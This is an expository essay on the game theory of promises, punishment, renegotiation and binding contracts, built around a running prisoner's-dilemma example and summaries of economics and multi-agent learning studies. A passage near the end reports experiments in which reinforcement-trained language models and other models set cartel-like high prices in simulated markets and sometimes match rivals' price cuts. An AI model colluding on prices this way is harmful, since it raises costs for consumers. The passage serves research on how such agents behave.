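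| What A does | Threatened punishment | Promised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and carries out its part at the sanction stage | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperates but never spends a point | 3 | 6 |
| Defects but carries out its part at the sanction stage | 2 | 4 |
| Defects and never spends a point | 2 | 5 |

Under the promise, A does best if it cooperates, collects B's reward and keeps its own point. B can do the same. Once both expect this, neither expects a reward, and each again compares 3 with 5.

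Making the reward larger wouldn't help, because *in a Nash equilibrium, no self-interested agent spends points on rewards or punishments in a situation that actually arises.* The sanction stage comes last, so nobody can respond to what an agent does there. If an agent's plan had it spend points in a situation that arises with positive probability, it could do better by changing only that response to "spend nothing", since it would keep the points and lose nothing.

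When everyone keeps the agreement, agents don't have to spend anything on threatened punishments, but they all have to spend something on promised rewards. Each agent therefore gains by withholding the reward, and its gain is exactly what it would have spent. Schelling likewise observed that someone who makes a promise has to carry it out if it works, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. Promising more than necessary wastes the excess, whereas an oversized threat that succeeds requires no extra spending.

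The same applies to praise. If praising a cooperator takes any effort that the giver would rather avoid, each agent gains by cooperating and then keeping quiet, however much the other would have valued the praise. There are three exceptions:

- **Free praise.** If praising costs the giver nothing, it has no reason to withhold it, though no reason to give it either. The promise can be part of an equilibrium if the praise is worth at least 2 points to the recipient.
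- **Praise that the giver enjoys.** Keeping the promise then leaves the giver better off than breaking it.
- **Binding rewards.** If the payment is automatic, the giver can't withhold it.

Agents could also add a stage in which they punish anyone who failed to give a promised reward. Giving the reward would then be one more action that the agreement requires, and the threat of punishment would enforce it.

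Fligler discusses an earlier proposal by the economists James Andreoni and Hal Varian, in which each player makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. These offers can bring about mutual cooperation, but a player may have to give up a substantial part of its payoff. Penalties for defecting, by contrast, don't change the payoffs from mutual cooperation.

A policy that threatens punishment stops being a Nash equilibrium if mistakes lead agents to carry out the threat, even rarely. Suppose A mistakes B's cooperation for defection 5% of the time. If A follows the policy, it loses a point by punishing B in one encounter out of twenty, so it would gain 0.05 points per encounter on average by never punishing. Accidental defections by B have the same effect, but defections that A fails to notice do not, because A doesn't punish them.

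If something bound A to punish regardless, B would expect to do better by cooperating only if A's judgement was good enough. If A punishes a cooperator by mistake with probability e and a defector with probability q, B expects 3 − 3e from cooperating and 5 − 3q from defecting, so q would have to exceed e by at least 2/3. Schelling shows that if a threat may fail for reasons unrelated to its size, such as a garbled message, a bound agent should choose the lowest probability of punishment that still deters. For A that is just above 2/3, so when the threat fails, A loses about two-thirds of a point on average instead of a full point.

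### What agreeing first adds

The agreed policy would be an equilibrium even if A and B had never spoken, provided each expected the other to follow it. But if A intends to punish defectors without B knowing, B expects 5 from defecting and defects. If A announces the sanction, B can take the 3-point loss into account before it acts. The learner described earlier, which didn't know about punishment in advance, needed eleven punishments in a row to learn not to defect.

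Each agent also learns from the agreement which equilibrium the other has in mind. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that everyone can believe in a plan only if it is a Nash equilibrium, because at least one player would prefer to depart from any other plan if everyone expected it. An agreement to cooperate with no sanctions is not an equilibrium. "Cooperate and punish defectors" is one, but so is "defect and never sanction", and A can't tell from the payoffs alone which of them B expects. Schelling's answer was that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and therefore to play it.

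Myerson illustrates this with two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs. Two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each. When a friendly person meets an aggressive one, the friendly one gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. On one island everyone expects friendliness, and on the other everyone expects aggression. People are equally rational on both islands, but anyone on the aggressive island who tries being friendly alone drops from 20 to 0, so they can do better only if everyone's expectations change.

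The sanction stage turns the running example into a problem of this kind. The next table compares the two equilibrium plans, with A's payoff first.

| | B follows the agreed policy | B defects and never sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the agreed policy** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects and never sanctions** | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will follow the agreed policy with probability x, following it earns A 3x − (1 − x), and defecting earns 2x + (1 − x). Following is at least as good as defecting when x is at least 2/3. Cooperating but never punishing would earn A one point more than following whenever B defected. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, talking is useless because A would defect whatever it believed about B. Here A's best choice depends on its beliefs, which talking could change.

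### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement can be a Nash equilibrium and still give neither side any information about what the other will do. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) presents Aumann's game as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
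| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. Hunting stag together is the best outcome for both, but hunting rabbits is much safer. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does the same with a probability of at least 7/8.

Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If she means it, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 9 instead of 0. If she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise in either case, so Calliope learns nothing from it. Artemis learns nothing from Calliope's promises for the same reason. Each should therefore do what she would have done without the agreement, which for a cautious hunter is to hunt rabbits.

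Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of messages. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to act on it if she expected the listener to believe it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Artemis's promise is self-committing, since she does better by hunting stag if she thinks Calliope will, but it isn't self-signalling. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither property.

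They accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. People start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of events matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if Artemis has already chosen her move when she speaks, but less clearly so if she chooses afterwards, because being believed then gives her a reason to do as she said. Schlag and Vida reach a similar result in a formal theory in which listeners believe messages whenever they can. They find that talk in Aumann's game is useless if it concerns moves already fixed, but leads the players to the better equilibrium if it concerns intentions.

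In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested this with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with anonymous, reshuffled partners. One player in each pair could send a written message about which action they intended to take. With Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, senders announced the risky, cooperative action in 89 of 90 cases, and both players took it in 77. Without messages, both players took it in only 17% of pairs. In a prisoner's dilemma run as a check, most senders also promised to cooperate, but both players did so in just 2 of 90 cases. The students were evidently willing to break a written promise when doing so earned them more.

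The order of message and choice mattered, as Farrell had suggested. In a version with slightly different payoffs, both players took the cooperative action in 88% of pairs when senders wrote the message before choosing, and in 38% when they chose first. Results varied so widely between groups in the choose-first version that they did not differ significantly from results without messages on Charness's most cautious statistical test.

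Other evidence supports Aumann. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found agreements fragile in games where each player prefers the other to cooperate whatever they plan to do themselves. In their version of Aumann's game, both players sent messages. They announced the cooperative action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without communication. When Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player send messages, 84% of pairs reached the better outcome. The two-way messages, the different participants and the use of handwritten notes may each explain some of the difference.

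Aumann's objection applies to the running example as it stands, even though the punishment is large enough to deter defection. If A plans to defect, it gets 2 when B follows the agreed policy and 1 when B defects without sanctioning. So A wants B to believe in the agreement even if A plans to break it, and B can learn nothing about A's plans from A's announcement.

A harsher punishment would change that. In a footnote about firms that invite each other to keep prices high, Farrell and Rabin observe that the invitation becomes self-signalling if punishment leaves a defector sufficiently worse off than if nobody had cooperated. For A, the outcome without cooperation is worth 1 and defecting against a punisher is worth 5 − s, so the punishment s has to exceed 4. Suppose both agents announce that they will spend 2 points to take 6 from a defector. An agent that planned to defect would end with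 −1 if its partner followed the agreed policy, so it would prefer that its partner had never agreed to it. Proposing the agreement is then evidence that an agent intends to keep it. The confidence that A needs in B also falls, from 2/3 to 3/7. All this requires A to believe that B would spend the 2 points.

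## Would anyone carry out the sanction once the deed is done?

A and B can agree on a punishment large enough to deter defection, but the punisher would have to give up points to carry it out after deterrence has already failed. Whether it would do so depends on what it wants at that last stage. Game theorists therefore start with the last stage and reason backward, a method called *backward induction*.

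At the sanction stage, self-interested agents keep their points regardless of what happened before. Both can foresee this, so they face the original payoff table when they act, and each defects. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore to defect and never sanction, which gives each a payoff of 1. The agreed policy is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect.

A larger threat is even harder to believe, since A would have to give up 2 points to take 6. Adding a fourth stage, in which agents can give up points to punish anyone who failed to punish, doesn't help. Nobody would give up points at the fourth stage, so nobody at the third would fear being punished there. The same reasoning applies however many stages of this kind A and B add, because nobody would punish at the last stage and so nobody would have a reason to punish at the one before it, all the way back to the third.

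The argument assumes that punishing lowers the punisher's payoff, that the last stage has only one equilibrium, and that agents always choose whatever gives them the highest payoff from then on. Without an outside enforcer, A and B can avoid its conclusion only if one of these assumptions is false.

### Sanctions that cost nothing

Suppose A can take 3 points from B without losing any of its own. After B defects, A has 0 points whether or not it punishes, so it loses nothing by keeping its word. B gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting and being punished. Neither agent can gain by changing its plan at any point, so the agreed policy is now subgame-perfect.

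*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) describes a lender who has such a sanction. The lender makes a borrower two loans in succession and chooses which of two projects each loan will fund. Both projects pay the lender the same interest, but one earns the borrower more. The borrower also incurs a fixed penalty for any default. Suppose interest is 10% and the penalty is 110. The penalty alone makes the borrower repay loans of up to 100. If the better project earns the borrower 30% and the worse one 10%, the lender can threaten to fund the worse project with the second loan. On a second loan of 100, that would cost the borrower 20, so the lender can safely raise the first loan to about 118, on which the borrower owes 130.

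An indifferent agent also has no reason to punish. A would be just as content to punish nobody, or to punish cooperators. If A lost even a thousandth of a point by taking B's 3 points, A would strictly prefer to do nothing, and the agreement would break down as before. Ray's borrower could offer the lender a small payment to choose the better project after all. If A is a reinforcement learner, the gradient that reduced punishment when punishing lowered its reward is zero when punishing leaves its reward unchanged, so its willingness to punish can drift in either direction.

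### A closing stage with two equilibria

After A and B have seen each other's actions, they may still have something to do together. Suppose each has notes from the job that are useful only alongside the other's. Each decides simultaneously whether to be warm and share them or be cold and keep them. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B is warm | B is cold |
|---|---|---|
| **A is warm** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
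| **A is cold** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to be warm, A gets 3 by being warm and 0 by being cold. If A expects B to be cold, A gets −1 by being warm and 0 by being cold. Each agent does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so mutual warmth and mutual coldness are both equilibria.

A and B can now agree to cooperate, to be warm afterwards if both did, and to be cold if either defected. An agent that cooperates gets 3 + 3 = 6. An agent that defects gets 5 + 0 = 5, because it gains 2 by defecting but loses 3 when both are cold afterwards. A also loses 3 points if B is the one who defects and both are cold, but A couldn't get those points by being warm alone. As long as each expects the other to be cold after a defection, both will be cold, and the plan is subgame-perfect.

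Benoit and Krishna (1985) used this idea in *Finitely Repeated Games* to prove that, under weak conditions, players who repeat a game often enough can come close to almost any average payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The payoffs must be possible in the game, and each player must get at least the minimum the others could hold them to. The basic theorem requires each player to have two different equilibrium payoffs in the single game. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so when it is repeated a fixed number of times, players in equilibrium still defect in every round.

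Their later survey, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998), treats every repeated game as a series of rounds followed by an "end-game". The end-game has a threat of size M if it has one equilibrium that follows good conduct and, for each player, another in which that player's payoff is at least M lower. When only one action stage comes before the end-game, the threat deters defection if M is at least the gain from defecting. In the example, M is 3 and the gain is 2.

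A closing game can also make punishment credible when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Suppose that sharing notes is worth only 1.5 to each agent, which is too little for coldness alone to deter a defection that gains 2. A and B keep the sanction stage, put the closing game after it, and agree to be cold only if someone fails to sanction as agreed. After B defects, A gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 by punishing and 0 by not punishing, so it punishes. B ends with 5 − 3 + 1.5 = 3.5, compared with 4.5 for cooperating. The closing game has to be worth more than the 1 point that the punisher loses, but it can be worth less than the 2 points that a defector gains.

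### Would they rather forgive?

Once B has defected, coldness can't undo it, and each agent would get 3 points more if both were warm. If they can talk again before the closing stage, B can suggest that both be warm anyway, and A would gain by agreeing. But if B foresees this, it expects 5 + 3 = 8 from defecting and only 6 from cooperating, so it defects.

Ray treats this as a paradox. In his example, two players can earn 4 each in the first round because good conduct leads to 3 each in the second and bad conduct to 1 each. A player who cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. If the players would always agree to the better second round, even after cheating, they can no longer earn 4 each in the first.

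An equilibrium is *renegotiation-proof* if the players would never all prefer to replace the rest of the plan with another plan they could still agree on. Ray's method for finding these equilibria starts at the last stage, discards any equilibrium if another is better for everyone, and works backwards with those that remain. In the notes example, only mutual warmth remains, so A and B will be warm whatever happened before. They therefore both defect in the first stage and end with 1 + 3 = 4 each instead of 6.

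Groups that decide by consensus can face a similar problem, as van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) show in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*. In their model, two members take turns making proposals. A proposer who demands x gains x at the other member's expense, unless the other member vetoes the proposal at a cost of 0.5. If each round counts for 0.8 of the one before, a demand of 0.9 can pass every time, provided a veto would lead to only empty proposals from then on. But a proposer in that stalemate would do better to demand 0.5, and the other member would let it pass because a veto would also cost 0.5. The threat of permanent stalemate therefore isn't credible. It becomes credible if the rules allow only the original demand or an empty proposal, because the proposer then can't lower its demand to 0.5.

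A and B could try to cut off communication after the action stage. A more robust solution is a closing game in which the injured agent gains from the punishment. Suppose they have a prize left to assign, and each names A or B. If both name the same agent, that agent gets 6 and the other gets 1. If they name different agents, both get 0. Each wants to name whoever the other names, so there are again two equilibria.

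The two players agree to cooperate, then to toss a coin that both can see and name the winner. If only one of them defected, they skip the toss and name the one who cooperated. The toss is worth an average of 3.5 points to each player.

| | Warm or cold | Assigning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 |
| Defect and face the agreed response | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Defect and be forgiven | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 |
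| What the injured agent gains by forgiving | 3 | −2.5 |

After defecting, B would like to go back to the coin, but A would lose 2.5 points by agreeing. No other way of assigning the prize is better for both, because they share at most 7 points. The plan also requires less trust than the notes example, where A would defect if it expected B to. Here, if A expects B to defect, A gets 0 + 6 = 6 by cooperating and 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 by defecting too, so it cooperates whatever it expects B to do.

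The prize has its own problems. B could insist that it will name itself whatever happens, and if A believed this, A would give in and take 1 point instead of 0. The agreement works only if both players expect to name whoever it specifies. A also gains 2.5 points if it can make B look like a defector when B cooperated, which matters once a third party's verdict determines which equilibrium they play.

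In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1993) found that in long games with a fixed end, the set of renegotiation-proof payoffs shrinks towards either a single combination of payoffs or a continuous range of efficient ones. A combination is efficient if no player could get more without another getting less.

Experiments with people have had mixed results on how much harm a second conversation does. In *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, Andersson and Wengström (2011) had people play a two-stage game. Talking beforehand significantly affected cooperation only when the players could not talk again between the stages, as the forgiveness objection predicts. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kuehn (2014) used two-period games in which collusion was an equilibrium only if cheating led to a worse equilibrium in the second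 period. Credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages, and promises to collude also helped. In these games, the chance to renegotiate increased collusion. People can use a second conversation to reproach a cheat as well as to forgive one, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

### Anger, honour and resolve

Backward induction also fails for agents that don't always do what earns them the most points from then on. The mildest case is an agent that overlooks small losses. Benoît and Krishna discuss equilibria in which no player could gain more than some fixed amount by changing its plan. If that amount is 1 point, A will punish B. They also note that a loss may be small compared with the whole game but large compared with what is left of it, which weakens the idea. When A decides whether to punish, the point it would lose by punishing is all that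 is still at stake.

The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as anger can make threats credible. An angry person wants to hurt whoever cheated them, even if they lose something by doing so. If hurting B is worth 1.5 points to A, then A gains half a point by punishing. If B knows this, it cooperates, and A loses nothing by being prone to anger. However, A's anger deters only B. A will still defect unless B would get angry too, or unless A dislikes breaking its word.

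*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an online essay, considers agents that keep their word when it no longer benefits them. It retells a puzzle in which a driver who can predict behaviour perfectly will rescue a traveller dying in the desert only if the traveller will pay afterwards. Once safe, the traveller gains nothing by paying, yet only travellers who would pay survive. The essay suggests that evolution has favoured minds that act on this kind of reason. A commenter replied that ordinary game theory is enough to explain the behaviour, because people dislike breaking promises and their body language makes them bad at lying. The commenter argued that an ordinary driver can therefore judge whether the promise is sincere, and that the traveller pays because breaking it would feel worse than paying.

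In the commenter's account, people have unusual payoffs but choose in the usual way. Two philosophers proposed a different way of choosing. David Gauthier's *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with others who are disposed to keep them, even when it could get more by cheating. Edward McClennen's *resolute* agent compares whole plans, chooses one, and carries it out even if it could later get more by departing from it.

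Sajja and colleagues prove in an appendix that a resolute agent can do well by planning to keep a contract. In the running example, B decides whether to accept the agreement, and will cooperate if it accepts. Without an agreement, both get 1. An ordinary A would defect after B accepted, leaving B with 0, so B would refuse. A resolute A chooses its plan first, and B can see it. B refuses if A plans to defect, which leaves A with 1, and accepts if A plans to cooperate, which gives A 3. A therefore plans to cooperate, and carries out that plan even though it could get 5 by defecting once B has accepted. The theorem requires that both gain from the agreement, that being cheated is worse for B than having no agreement, and that B knows A's plan before accepting.

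In a second theorem, B can also cheat after accepting the contract. A's best plan is then to keep the contract if B keeps it and to defect if B doesn't, because a plan to keep it unconditionally would encourage B to cheat. A needs resolve only to keep the contract when B has kept it, since defecting against a cheat is usually in A's immediate interest.

In the running example, A loses a point by punishing B, so A needs resolve for that too, and the same reasoning supports having it. If B can see A's plan, A gets 3 points by planning to cooperate and punish defectors, and at most 1 from a plan without punishment. A could also use resolve for extortion, by planning to defect and to punish B unless B cooperated. If B had no way to refuse to deal with A, it would cooperate and get 0 points rather than −2.

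Sajja and colleagues point out that resolve doesn't rule out small breaches. If A could cheat in a way that left B with 1.5 points, B would accept the contract knowing that it would be cheated, because it would get only 1 point by refusing. A's best plan would then be to cheat. If the breach comes late, the victim has little left to withhold in response. A victim that foresaw a large late breach could still refuse the contract at the start, but neither refusing nor withholding would prevent a breach that is both small and late.

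Critics of Gauthier accept that having such a disposition can be advantageous but deny that this makes acting on it rational. After B has defected, A would be a point better off without its resolve, and punishing B cannot bring back the cooperation A hoped for. But B's choice depends on whether A would in fact punish and whether B can tell.

### A disposition that nobody can see

B cooperates only if it believes there is at least a 2/3 probability that A would punish a defection. Suppose some share of agents would punish, and B can judge from A's manner or code whether A is one of them. Suppose also that B's judgement is equally reliable for punishers and non-punishers. The table shows how often B must judge correctly for an agent that looks like a punisher to deter it.

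| Share of agents that would punish | How often B must be right |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 67% |
| 1/4 | 86% |
| 1/10 | 95% |

If B can't tell agents that would punish from agents that wouldn't, A's disposition to punish has no effect on what B does. A loses a point each time it punishes a defector, so a reinforcement learner would gradually stop punishing. If B relies on appearances, an agent that looked angry but never punished would do better than a truly angry one, because it would deter defectors without losing points by punishing. The more such agents there are, the less B can infer from an angry look.

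Sajja and colleagues mention several ways one agent might know another's plan, including past conduct and, between AI agents, simulating what the other will do. In a one-shot encounter, B knows nothing of A's past conduct, so it has to inspect or simulate A, or read A's behaviour during the meeting.

A much smaller chance of punishment deters players in long games. Benoît and Krishna construct equilibria in which each player has a small probability of being indifferent between all outcomes, and so willing to carry out any punishment. Even a small chance of being punished for many rounds means a large expected loss. In the running example, the punishment happens once and takes only 3 points, so a small chance of it doesn't deter B.

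### Restraint with no punishment behind it

Learning agents can cooperate for a long time without showing whether they would punish a defection. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they would, both in repeated play, where punishment should be easier to sustain than in a one-shot game.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, studied agents that set prices for two competing firms. If both keep prices high, they can share the profit that a monopolist would earn, but each has an incentive to undercut the other. Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. They compared the other firm's prices in the copy and the original. Both versions used the same random draws, so apart from small computing differences, any change came from the forced cut.

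Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small language model against different scripted rivals, then paired the trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run against each of two rivals, with profits and losses given as multiples of what a firm earns in one period of ordinary competition.

| The model trained against | Profit per period | Response to a 10% cut | Result for the firm that cut |
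|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copied its last price | 1.50 | None | Gains 0.39 |
| A rival that often undercut it | 1.49 | Matches the cut in full | Loses 0.18 |

Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned almost the same. But the first model had only learned to avoid being punished and never punished anyone itself, and this was true in all three runs of that kind. The second model did punish undercutting, but only because it had learned to copy its rival's price. Only four of nine such runs produced pairs that made a 10% cut unprofitable, and in further tests cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other firm matched them.

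A costly price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting for a while, and would have earned the model more than matching the rival's cuts. The model didn't learn to wage one in any of the nine runs. In each run it tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut. Simpler learners that tried every price, and had thirty times as much experience, discovered the war in 49 of 50 runs. When Tran and Yu forced some wars during training, the model learned to wage them in all four main runs, but in three of those it did so only in situations like the ones where Tran and Yu had forced them.

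Tran and Yu also tested models that had instructions but no such training. Some open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and matched price cuts, though it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. So when a model says it will punish, that is weak evidence that it will.

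Van Elteren and Kleshnina trained pairs of learners in a version of their veto game that allowed only two proposals, one modest and one demanding. Some vetoes started a punishment phase. In one setting, each round had a 23 in 24 chance of leading to another, and 1,000 pairs played for two million rounds. By the end, proposals passed in 95.1% of rounds. The researchers then worked out each learner's full plan and looked for situations in which the learner could gain by departing from it.

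In 88.9% of pairs, neither learner could gain by changing its plan in any situation that the pair's plans led to from ordinary play. Only 0.3% of pairs also met this condition in every other situation, as subgame perfection requires. Most of the failures involved punishment, revised proposals or offers that the pair did not usually make. Punishment took up just 0.1% of the final training rounds, so the learners had little experience of it. The result depended partly on the learners' initial estimates of what each action was worth. When these were higher, the learners agreed less often, in 76.6% of rounds, but 38% to 39% of pairs met the full requirement.

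More training helped slowly. After 200 million rounds, 26 of 100 pairs with the original starting estimates passed. Van Elteren and Kleshnina also started 600 pairs on a plan with a credible punishment, in a setting where the plan was subgame-perfect. All of them abandoned it within 300 rounds, usually after one learner began to veto demanding proposals that the plan required it to let pass. Although no agent would gain by leaving the plan, the learners did so because they were still experimenting and their estimates were noisy.

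## What changes if the promised sanctions are binding?

Until now, A has had to decide, after B defects, whether to give up a point to punish B. A binding contract removes that decision. If both agree to fine any defector, and something outside their control transfers the points, B doesn't need to work out whether A would want to punish it.

Suppose a defector pays 3 points to its partner, and the two fines cancel if both defect. The table gives A's payoff first.

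| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A gets 3 by cooperating, whatever B does, and 2 or 1 by defecting. As with Fligler's automatic penalties, any fine above 2 makes cooperation an agent's best action whatever the other does, because an agent can gain at most 2 by defecting. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, and A can cooperate without trusting B.

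A binding promise works as well as a binding threat. If each agent must give its partner 3 points for cooperating, the transfers cancel when both cooperate, and a lone cooperator receives 3 points from the defector. The resulting payoffs are the same as those in the table. Promised rewards failed earlier only because each agent could keep its points after the other had cooperated.

Contracts are one of several binding devices. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train a mediator that acts for any agent that lets it. Other researchers study programs that read each other's code before choosing an action.

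### Contracts for reinforcement learners

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, added contracts to the games that reinforcement learners play. Each encounter has three steps:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which sets how many points will move between the agents after each combination of situation and actions, plus any payment due on signing. The payments always sum to zero.
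2. Every agent accepts or rejects it. A single rejection voids it.
3. The agents play. If all of them accepted, the contract changes their rewards automatically. Otherwise they play the original game.

Agents can still take any action, but they can't break the contract, because the payments are part of their reward. This also solves both problems with punishing after the fact. B's fine lowers its reward in the same encounter in which it defects, and A doesn't have a habit of punishing that it might unlearn because punishing lowers its own reward.

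Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the largest total reward the game allows. The running example shows how the proof works. A and B can get at most 6 points between them, and B gets 1 if it rejects the contract, so A can't get more than 5. A can reach 5 by proposing a heavy fine for defecting and a transfer of 2 points from B to A on signing. Both then cooperate, which leaves A with 3 + 2 and B with 3 − 2. Since A keeps everything above B's 1 point, A wants the total to be as large as possible.

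B gains nothing by accepting an offer of exactly 1, but it still accepts in equilibrium. If B refused, A would have to offer slightly more than 1, and whatever amount A chose, a slightly smaller one would also be enough. A would then have no best offer, so there would be no equilibrium. A, the proposer, therefore gets the whole gain of 4 points. A designer could limit the payments to make the division fairer, though this might reduce the total.

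The theorem assumes, among other things, that contracts are "rich enough", meaning they can impose payments as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game. It also assumes that only one agent makes proposals. If different agents propose at different times, an early proposer can steer the game into a situation where it would do well by rejecting the next contract, which can lower the total payoff.

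The proof also assumes that each agent's acceptance is decisive. Tewolde and colleagues point out that when agents vote on a contract, rejecting it and defecting remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because accepting changes nothing if another agent rejects it.

Finally, the contract's payments have to depend on who broke the plan. Christoffersen and colleagues call deviations *detectable* if the situation that follows shows whether everyone kept to the plan and, if not, which agent departed from it. A contract can then refer to situations alone, which makes the set of contracts much smaller. If an enforcer saw only the total score in the running example, a total of 5 would show that one agent had defected, but not which one. Any payment due at that total would go to the same agent whoever had defected, so it would reward that agent for defecting. No payments based on the total could make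 mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

In the experiments, groups of two, four and eight learners played five games, with five runs of each version. In the prisoner's dilemma for n agents, each agent got n points if all cooperated and 1 if all defected. In a mixed group, each defector got n + 1 and each cooperator got nothing. Learners with contracts reached full cooperation at every group size, for a total of 64 points in a group of eight. Learners that trained separately ended in mutual defection, for a total of 8 in a group of that size, as did learners that could give each other points without committing to do so beforehand.

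Training was harder in more complicated games. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game that Yang and colleagues also used, agents under the contract received a reward for each piece of waste they removed. Standard training did poorly with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to choose between contracts before learning how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had agents play under random contracts for the first nine-tenths of training, and only then learn which to propose and accept. In the three complicated games, this method did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in one two-agent game with plenty of apples for both. In a simple public-goods game, it did worse than ordinary training with contracts.

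The researchers decided which actions each contract would reward or fine, and the learners chose only the amount. The experiments therefore don't test whether learners can choose those actions themselves, which is a harder problem.

### When each agent can make its own offers

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain without cost will agree on an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that this can fail even when offers are binding and cost nothing to make. In their model, both players announce at the same time what each will pay the other after each possible outcome, and neither needs the other's consent.

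Suppose A and B each offer the other 3 points for cooperating, which produces the table above. A can do better by instead promising to hand back B's 3 points if A cooperates, which cancels B's offer, and to give B 1.1 points if B cooperates. Whatever B does, A now does best by defecting. B can foresee this, so it cooperates and gets 1.1 rather than the 1 it would get by defecting. A ends with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 instead of 3, and their combined score falls from 6 to 5.

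Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as what it could secure if it were the only one able to make offers. In the running example, this is 4 for each agent, or as close to 4 as it likes. They prove that two players can sustain an outcome only if each gets at least its solo payoff. A and B would need 8 points between them, but the game has at most 6 to share, so no pair of fixed offers can sustain mutual cooperation. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, however, the solo payoffs would be 3 each, and A and B could sustain cooperation.

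Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this problem because their agents sign a single contract that nobody can add to. Jackson and Wilkie likewise suggest that a clause forbidding further contracts would help.

A third player also helps. An agent can promise to pay each of the other two a large sum if it defects. Another player who wanted to cancel that promise would have to return both sums but would receive only one. Jackson and Wilkie show that with three or more players, binding offers can sustain any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. The third player doesn't need a stake in the game, so A and B could use an outsider who holds their deposits.

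### Pledging in small steps

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) obtains a stronger result without an outside player by letting players build up their commitments over several rounds. In each round, a player can add only a small, capped amount to what it will give up in any outcome, and it can pledge to destroy points as well as transfer them. Another round follows only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, they play the game immediately, with the pledges made so far in force.

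With a cap of 0.5 in the running example, both agents pledge in each of five rounds to destroy another 0.5 of their own points if they defect while the other cooperates. A lone defector would then get 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so each agent does better by cooperating if it expects the other to. They stop pledging and both cooperate, so neither destroys any points.

If A departs from this plan in any round, B ends the pledging and both defect. Unlike above, A cannot induce B to cooperate while A defects, because A can add only 0.5 in one round and B gets 1 by defecting. A gets at most 1 by departing from the plan and 3 by following it.

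Geffner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Apart from some degenerate cases, players can reach any division of the largest possible total payoff in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as long as everyone does strictly better than in some Nash equilibrium of the original game. They don't prove that players will reach such a division, and A and B could still stop after the first round and defect.

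The order of commitments can matter too. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies advice from an informed party, such as a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective and can promise a refund. If the shopkeeper and customer commit simultaneously, their total payoff can fall below that of every equilibrium without payments. If the customer commits first, some equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total, but another may be worse than anything in the original game.

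### Language models that write their own contracts

Tewolde and colleagues had language models propose contracts, vote on them, and then accept or reject the winner. Contracts raised the models' score from 7 to 80 on a scale where 100 means everyone cooperates. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared binding agreements with merely verbal ones. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Neither started with any chips of the other's colour, so on many boards at least one needed help. A player scored 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if it reached the goal, and nothing otherwise.

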